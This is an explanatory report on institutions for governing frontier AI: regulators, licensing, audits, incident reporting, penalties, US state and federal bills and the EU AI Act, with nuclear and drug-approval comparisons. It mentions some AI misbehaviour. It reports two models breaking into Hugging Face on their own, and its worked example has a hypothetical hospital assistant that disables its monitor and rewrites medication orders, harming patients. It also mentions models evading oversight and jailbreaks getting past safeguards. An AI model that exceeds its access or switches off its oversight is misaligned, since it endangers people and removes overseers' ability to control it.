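# Institutions for governing powerful AI: regulators, audits and certification, monitoring, and liability for harm

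## What is an AI governance system, and what problems is it meant to solve?

AI governance consists of the laws, public agencies and private checks through which a society controls how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Proposals for governing the most powerful systems often include the same few institutions. A public regulator writes and enforces rules. Outside auditors and certifiers examine developers and their products. An authority tracks who builds and runs the strongest models, and courts make someone pay when an AI system injures a person. Many countries already use similar institutions in other industries to license nuclear plants, inspect aircraft and let patients sue the makers of defective medicines.

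All of these institutions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, now more than 31,000, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs kept training. The other demand in the letter has had a longer life. The signatories wanted developers and policymakers to set up, at a minimum:

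- regulators that deal only with AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power;
- watermarks and other means of telling real content from synthetic and of tracing leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

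Much of the law since then applies to *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Capability is hard to judge from outside, so legislators usually set a threshold for *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets it at 10²⁶ operations. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a broadly useful model that is capable enough to threaten public safety. A model could meet one definition but not the other, since a small model could be dangerous and an enormous one harmless.

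A *frontier developer* is a company that trains a frontier model. Its *safety framework* is its written set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks, and for deciding whether to use or release a model. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, testers might give a model access to a mock company network, tell it to steal a file, and record how far it gets.

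### How much of the list is now law

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its general law on AI, the AI Act, has put duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It started with the mildest of these powers, requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

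In the United States, the new law comes from the states. California's governor signed the country's first frontier safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and created a channel for reporting safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules for developers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and large developers must register with it by the same date. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. It added a new requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement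 starts in 2028.

Progress on the rest of the list is more uneven. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) confirms that AI-generated content in the EU has had to carry machine-readable marks since August 2026. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, the part closest to product certification, have been delayed until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Tracking has begun with companies more than with computers; a developer's filing in Illinois lists its names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but nothing about chips or data centres.

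These state laws change liability least. Neither the Illinois act nor the New York act gives an injured person a new right to sue.

### Three problems

Most of the people whom an AI accident could hurt have no dealings with the company behind the model. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-run cyberattack may never have heard of the developer, and has no subscription to cancel in protest. Economists call this an externality, because the developer earns the revenue from an early release while strangers bear part of the risk. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that holds a model back for two months of testing bears the full cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival in the meantime. Trager and colleagues see the same pressure on states. They add that the harm crosses borders easily, since people almost anywhere can use a model over the internet, and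 a pathogen designed with AI in one country can start an outbreak in another.

The developer also knows more about its model than anyone else. Its staff see the evaluation results, odd behaviour during training, security lapses and near misses. Unless a law requires the company to share this information, outsiders learn only what it chooses to publish. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

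Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they may still not know enough. The signatories of the 2023 letter thought that not even a model's creators could understand, predict or reliably control it. To the extent that they were right, forcing developers to disclose what they know will solve only part of the problem, and somebody will also have to discover what nobody knows yet.

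Some harms are also too large for any company to pay for. A hypothetical developer might have assets of $20 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that costs other people $200 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the developer's own expected loss is a thousandth of $20 billion, or $20 million. If a precaution costing $100 million a year would remove the risk, the company would lose money by buying it, even though it would be well worth the price to society. In general, where *p* is the probability of the accident, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, society's expected loss is *p* × *H* and the developer's is at most *p* × min(*H*, *A*), which is smaller whenever the harm exceeds the assets.

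Lawyers call a defendant in this position *judgment-proof*. The arithmetic probably overstates the problem for some executives, who care about more than the company's finances and would have to live through the catastrophe too. It also leaves out the fact that compensation requires working courts and living claimants, and neither might exist in the worst scenarios.

No single institution deals with all three problems. An audit narrows the gap in knowledge but doesn't increase what a company can pay. Liability makes the developer pay for strangers' losses, up to the limit of its assets, but victims will struggle to prove a case if they can't find out what happened inside the company.

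In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call a poor fit between a rule and its target "regulatory mismatch", and they think it is common in AI proposals. They cite a case from 2010, when news of a synthetic life form raised fears of home-made bioweapons and led to calls to restrict scientific know-how. The amateur biologists turned out to be fairly harmless, at least for the time being. Guha and colleagues suspected that restricting language models for biosecurity would repeat the mistake, because it was unclear how much the models added to what a library or Wikipedia already offered. That argument was about the models of 2023 and is now dated, but the principle behind it still holds: whoever proposes a rule should be able to name the harm and explain how compliance would reduce it.

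Guha and colleagues also warn that the goals of regulation conflict once they are spelled out in detail. The Illinois act, for example, requires a developer to publish its audit report but lets it redact anything that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Each redaction hinders thieves, but also outsiders who want to check the company's claims. Guha and colleagues would start by addressing the gap in knowledge, through reports of adverse events and public oversight of private auditors, rather than by building a new super-agency for AI.

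### Before harm and after it

Licensing, standards and audits apply before anything goes wrong. Under *licensing*, an activity is illegal until a public authority permits it. A *standard* is a published description of acceptable practice. In an *audit*, an outsider with access to information the public does not have examines a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. Liability and penalties apply afterwards, when a court orders a company to compensate a victim or pay the state.

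Rules that apply after harm has occurred, such as liability, are still meant to prevent it, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care. They also require less foresight from officials, who don't need to know in advance which precaution is right. But someone has to be hurt before these rules apply. That is a serious defect when the harm is irreversible, though it doesn't settle whether liability could ever replace regulation.

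The two overlap somewhat. If a large developer skips its audit or departs from its own safety framework, the attorney general of Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, even if no one was hurt.

Rules also differ in whether they apply to a model or to the company that develops it. In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release, while the safety framework, yearly audit and whistleblower protections are duties of the company. Models are hard to regulate because developers keep adjusting them after release, and at some point an adjusted model becomes a new one. The Illinois act leaves each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when that has happened. Duties on the company avoid some of this difficulty and also cover models that the company never releases.

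Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries. An international organisation would check whether a state's oversight of AI met minimum standards, and participating states would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from countries that failed. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation and other industries with international standards.

### One model from training to accident

Suppose a Chicago company called Larkfield, large enough that every duty in the Illinois act applies to it, starts training a frontier model called Heron in early 2028.

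*Training.* Larkfield has already published its safety framework and filed its disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The agency puts the company on a public list and charges it a share of the scheme's running costs, but does not judge Heron. A licensing authority could refuse permission at this point, but none of the laws described above created one.

*Internal use.* By the summer, Larkfield's engineers are using Heron to write code and run experiments, but no customer has used it yet. A rule that applied only at release would not cover this period. Illinois requires Larkfield's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including that the model evades the company's oversight. Larkfield must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Evaluators test what Heron can do. Each year an auditor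 reads the unredacted documents and reports on whether Larkfield has done what the act requires, which is a narrower question than whether Heron is safe. A safety employee with good reason to think that Heron poses a catastrophic danger can report it to the attorney general, and Larkfield may not retaliate.

*Release.* In the autumn Larkfield sells access to Heron in America and Europe. It publishes the transparency report, which summarizes its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. In Europe the AI Office can now ask for documents, test the model and order changes. It can also require a provider to take a model off the market, as Gao notes. The Illinois agency has no such power under the state's act.

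*Accident.* A software company builds a hospital assistant on Heron. One night the assistant switches off the program that monitors it and rewrites medication orders, and eleven patients fall ill before engineers cut it off. That is well below the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the act's definition of *catastrophic risk*, but the event may still count as a "critical safety incident", a term that includes a loss of control that causes bodily injury. The act does not define "loss of control", so Larkfield may dispute whether the event counts. If it does, Larkfield must tell the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If more lives are in immediate danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety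 Bill Signed Into Law*.

If Larkfield reports late, the attorney general of Illinois can sue for a penalty, but the money goes into a state fund, not to the patients. The act doesn't change the patients' existing rights, so they have to go to the ordinary courts to establish whether Larkfield, the software company or the hospital owes them anything.

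## What would an AI regulator do, and what powers would it need?

A regulator is a public body that can make an industry follow rules. The Illinois agency that keeps Larkfield's filings is only partly a regulator, since it can list the company and bill it but can't make the company change Heron or switch it off. To deal with a dangerous model from start to finish, a regulator would have to write rules, collect information, inspect, order corrections, halt a model in an emergency and punish companies that disobey. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having all of these powers. In the United States, most of them exist only in proposed legislation.

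Several of the American examples below come from the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, but the July text shows in unusual detail how a federal regulator might work.

### Writing the rules

Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules by "notice and comment", the usual method for American agencies. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may object in writing, and a court can strike down a final rule that ignores serious objections. According to *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

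These requirements might not constrain developers much. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires a framework to identify the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but it refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which seems to leave the choice to the company. The biggest developers would also have to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, defined as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion of benefits and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on a plain reading the model passes, even though no nuclear regulator would license a reactor on those odds.

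Another weakness of the July text is that it lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that defines a frontier model, but not lower it. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability, because training methods become more efficient. A regulator worried about models below the threshold would have to ask Congress to lower it.

Europe's AI Act sets the duties of model providers. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

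### Collecting information

California, New York and Illinois get most of their information by requiring developers to publish it. Each new model's transparency report must state what the model is for and what restrictions apply to its use. Large developers (in California, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also publish their safety framework and follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies published safety frameworks as the point on which American states and foreign governments are starting to agree.

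| State | Who receives the reports | Who can sue | Highest penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | $1 million |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

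Companies must also report serious incidents, but the state laws generally count an event as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury or a loss of property, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The July FRONTIER text counts any loss of control over a frontier model, so a regulator using that definition would also hear about near misses. In aviation, much of the learning comes from near misses.

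Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from a provider without waiting for their publication or first suspecting a breach. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider whose response is incomplete or misleading.

### Inspecting

A regulator needs access to the model to check whether a provider's documents are accurate. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when the documents were not enough to judge whether the provider complied, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider may have to share its source code as well as give ordinary access to the model.

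None of the three American states can do this. Illinois will rely on a private auditor that the developer hires, while California and New York will rely mostly on what developers and whistleblowers tell them.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes further than the EU. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developer used them internally or released them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff had earlier called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

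The nuclear industry has worked like this for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating power plant, with their own offices and free access to the site. Because they are there every day, they notice things the company would not think to write down.

### Ordering a correction

Most violations don't justify shutting anything down, so Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission a range of measures. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk to the whole EU if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Before using any of these measures, the Commission may negotiate with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises legally binding. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in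 the EU's courts.

The July FRONTIER text provides fewer powers in this middle range. Government-licensed private bodies would assess the biggest developers and prescribe corrective action. The Under Secretary would oversee those bodies, though with no general power to order a developer to fix a model that was worrying but not yet an emergency. State attorneys general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, but lawsuits are slow, and the framework may be too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

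### Halting a model in an emergency

Suppose the July text had become law and, in 2028, a licensed assessor finds that Heron can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out what would follow:

1. The assessor refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. Larkfield gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days.
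3. To go on longer, the Secretary has to make a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". This final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a fresh finding.
4. Larkfield can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. After that it can go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court.

An order could stop Larkfield from selling Heron, using it internally, or training it further. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

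Whether the bill covers Heron depends on the meaning of "imminent". Heron's knowledge of pathogens is dangerous today, but perhaps nobody is planning to misuse it, and an attack could be years away or never come. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers Heron, because the risk is already present even if no attack is under way. But a judge might well read "imminent" in its everyday sense and ask whether anyone was about to attack. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying which meaning it intends.

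The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the July bill left developers to decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat. The same is true of any emergency power, because the model stays on sale until the government notices the danger and acts.

A halt order also has practical limits. It can't recall a model that a thief has copied or that the developer has published for anyone to download, and it is little use if the developer can't stop its own system. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to keep a working means of shutting their models down. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

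### Punishing

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. The highest penalty in New York or Illinois for a repeated violation is $3 million, which that developer would take in within about 80 minutes. The state could sue over several violations at once, but even ten maximum penalties would total less than a day's revenue.

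The federal bills use daily fines. The July FRONTIER text allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for ordinary breaches and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, and makes wilful defiance a crime. The Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million and $20 million a day. In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or eleven days' revenue. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

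### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and can't compel a developer to cooperate. It also has no statute of its own. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

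*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order that month setting up voluntary national security reviews of frontier models and explicitly ruling out compulsory approval before release. It also reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that month requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The report comes from a minor trade site and needs confirmation. If it is right, the government restricted the models without any AI law. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

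The White House also has an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Hashim and colleagues, it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. No statute backs the deadline, so a company that missed it probably wouldn't be fined. But it would risk displeasing the president, who could deny it contracts or export licences, and that may be enough to make it comply. This way of regulating isn't very predictable, because the president could change the demands at any time.

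### Four proposals for a federal law

Congress has not yet passed a law creating an AI regulator. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December, there were three serious proposals for frontier models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

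Anthropic has circulated a fourth text. *Politico* published the confidential draft in October, and the company confirmed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | Who sets and checks the standards | Who can block a model | On what showing | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards; developers write frameworks and private verifiers assess them | Commerce Department | In the July text, a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Stronger state laws survive |
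| MONITOR Act | The new regulator sets up the evaluations; private verifiers carry them out | The new regulator, by withholding approval | None: the developer needs approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government sets standards and tests models itself | Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; a separate emergency power covers serious and immediate danger | Stronger state laws survive |
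| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators, whom developers may pay, register with the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, through a court | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Overrides some state laws |

Unlike the others, the SAFE draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight over their development, Hashim and colleagues report. In effect, CAISI could ban AI research that runs without people. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

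The biggest known change in the FRONTIER Act concerns *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. A June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed this to catastrophic risk, leaving the states free to legislate on issues like child safety and privacy. That won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. But the July clause had no end date and would have taken effect at once, while the private verification system meant to replace the state laws would, in ARI's view, have taken years to set up. In the meantime, neither the states nor the verifiers would have been checking much. Trahan's revision would not preempt stronger state laws. The bill has lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte,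 over the revision, at least for now. He is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version.

Only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse. The sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

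Anthropic's draft drew the sharpest criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This seems right if the Commerce Department can already use export licences to restrict a model, because the draft would require the department to prove an imminent danger in court first. The July FRONTIER text has a milder version of the same problem, because it would let federal officials restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic defended its draft as a set of "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

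### Can one body promote an industry and police it?

The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and all four proposals would make it the regulator. The United States has given one agency both roles before. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and also to keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics were accusing the commission of neglecting safety in order to promote the industry. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of its own experts doubted the safety rules it was defending.

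Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new NRC took over licensing and safety, and a separate energy agency took over research and promotion.

The separation removed the formal conflict of interest but didn't solve the problem. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated and concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC had inherited most of its staff and habits from the old regulator, and those habits changed only after the accident.

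One argument against separation is that a body responsible only for safety may become too cautious, because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. Critics say this happened to the NRC after the 1979 accident, although utilities had already started cancelling reactors because demand was weak and borrowing was expensive. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

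The history supports separating the two jobs but suggests that separation achieves less than its advocates hope. The closest proposal for AI is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry and would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A separate department would not share Commerce's sales mission, but it would still depend on the companies for knowledge and staff.

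Kemeny's commission described what is called *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Capture can start before the regulator exists, if companies write the law. In September, dozens of groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets binding standards. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they argue that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to.

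Some defences against regulatory capture are fairly simple. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. The July FRONTIER text would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the private verifiers were still independent. Strong state laws also help, because a company that has won over one federal office still has to deal with the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois.

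### Staff, pay and money

Whatever its legal powers, a regulator that can't understand a model has to rely on what the developer says about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal requirement to check models before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

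Government AI bodies have far fewer resources than the largest AI developers or the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. A company at the threshold for the top tier of the July FRONTIER text spends $10 billion on AI development over three years, or $10 million about every 26 hours. In 2025 the European Commission counted more than 125 people in its AI Office, many of whom worked on things other than the safety of frontier models. The NRC, which oversees 94 power reactors as well as other users of nuclear material, had about 2,800 staff in the mid-2020s and a budget of nearly $1 billion a year.

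Pay is probably harder to fix than headcount. The general pay scale for American civil servants had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, while an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn more than $1 million. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in finance by letting the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the general scale. Some researchers would accept a lower salary for public work, but a regulator can't count on finding enough of them every year.

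Funding is not much of an obstacle. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and Illinois will charge developers for its scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If they split a regulator's $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or about 0.6% of what the smallest top-tier company spends on AI development annually. An agency that depends on fees may hesitate to drive a payer out of business, but Congress can reduce that risk by setting the fees in law rather than letting the agency negotiate them.

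### Too slow, or too powerful?

Legislation takes years and AI models change in months. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Its emergency power, however, would start almost immediately. Under the July FRONTIER text, developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors.

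Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes private verification of AI, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that lawmakers shouldn't try to write perfect, permanent rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results and could update their tests without waiting for Congress. But somebody has to license the verifiers first, and the market barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent. Government testing seems the better option for the next few years, provided that the government can hire the testers. The emergency power can take effect before the rest of a law, because the official who uses it doesn't need a finished rulebook.

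Other critics fear a regulator that could use its powers too easily. An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so. A president might use the power against a developer whose chatbot criticized the government, or to help a friendlier rival. Evaluators stationed inside every laboratory would give the state an early look at tools for hacking and surveillance.

Under the July FRONTIER text, orders expire, the government has to justify them and a court can overturn them, which addresses part of this concern. Those safeguards don't cover informal pressure, such as a private phone call from the White House. But the government may have power over AI even without a regulator. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency's decisions, so a developer that gets an export licensing letter has fewer rights than it would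 have under the bill. A company worried about arbitrary government might reasonably prefer a regulator whose powers the law defines.

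## Should a developer need permission before training or releasing a model?

A licence requires a developer to get an authority's approval before running a model, whereas an emergency order stops a model that is already running. Several weaker arrangements fall between a licence and an unrestricted launch, and they differ mainly in whether the authority can refuse permission.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Can the authority refuse? | Example |
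|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority about the model | No | EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations |
| Registration | Join an official list and keep the entry current | Not because of the model's risks | New York, from January 2027 |
| Compulsory evaluation | Hand the model over for testing | Only if the developer won't cooperate | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill |
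| Waiting period | Notify, then wait a fixed time | Yes, if it acts before the time runs out | Human trials of new drugs in the US |
| Licence | Wait for a positive decision | Yes | Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act |

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the bill in the third row in September 2025. It would make developers of advanced models take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, and fine those that deployed a model without doing so at least $1 million a day. It would require only participation, so a developer could apparently release a model that did badly in the tests. The choice of department makes some sense because, as Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, it runs the national laboratories, with their large computers, and guards nuclear weapons secrets, which helps in testing whether a model gives such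 secrets away.

### Where in a model's life a licence could apply

Smith divides frontier development into hardware, training and deployment, each of which could need its own licence. Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to sell it. A government could instead issue a single licence at the start, with conditions for every later stage.

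Before Larkfield trains Heron, the hypothetical model, an authority has no model to test and can judge only Larkfield's security, its plans and the results from smaller models. But only a check at this point protects against theft during training. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing the finished model from a poorly secured computing cluster.

The period before internal use is a good time to test Heron, because the model exists but few people have access to it. However, a rule requiring permission at that point is the hardest to enforce, because outsiders can't see when engineers start using a model. A rule that applies at release is much easier to enforce because releases are public, though by then Heron may have been writing Larkfield's code for months.

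Because developers keep adjusting released models, a licence that covered only the original would soon be out of date. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by reviewing larger changes more strictly. In the United States, a company needs prior approval for a major change to how it makes a drug, gives 30 days' notice of many moderate changes, and lists minor ones in a yearly report. It can add a stronger warning to the label immediately and get approval afterwards. An AI rule could likewise let developers add safeguards immediately and require approval only for changes that add capabilities, so that the licence doesn't delay repairs.

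### How a drug gets approved

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective for a particular use.

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to try it on people. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial may begin.
2. In phase 1, some 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to find a safe dose. This takes several months.
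3. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, over months or a couple of years, to see whether it seems to work and what the side effects are.
4. In phase 3, often 300 to 3,000 patients take part, usually for one to four years. Researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, on a measure they chose in advance.
5. The company submits the results and pays a fee of more than $4 million. The FDA aims to decide on a new drug about a year after it receives the application, or eight months for a priority drug.
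6. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies or withdraw the drug.

Getting a drug from its first human trial to approval commonly takes around eight years, and only about one drug in ten is approved. Estimates of the cost per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed, range from around $1 billion to well over $2 billion.

FDA drug approval began as a waiting period. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, sales could start. In 1960 this system kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market only because one FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug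 caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

### How a reactor gets licensed

Under the older of two American procedures for licensing nuclear plants, a utility first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis and an environmental study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff review the application, an independent committee of experts advises, and the commission holds a hearing. Inspectors monitor construction. The utility then applies for a separate licence to operate, submitting the final design and emergency plans.

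The drawback is that a utility can spend billions on a plant before knowing whether it may run. In 1989 the commission therefore introduced a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. Inspectors then confirm that the utility built what it promised. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in March 2008 and got it in February 2012. The first of their two new reactors entered service in 2023. The pair cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, mostly because of construction problems rather than licensing.

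Licensing can still be expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for approval of one design. In 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

### Does AI meet the conditions that make these systems work?

Drug and reactor regulators know roughly what they are measuring, but nobody can calculate the yearly chance that Heron helps someone start an epidemic. Researchers in a cancer trial can count how many patients are still alive after two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, and engineers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate that figure.

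AI has no shared scale even for smaller questions, such as how serious a *jailbreak* is (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the trick. Such a scale would be useful, but this one is a draft, and regulators would be using it to judge the products of the companies that wrote it.

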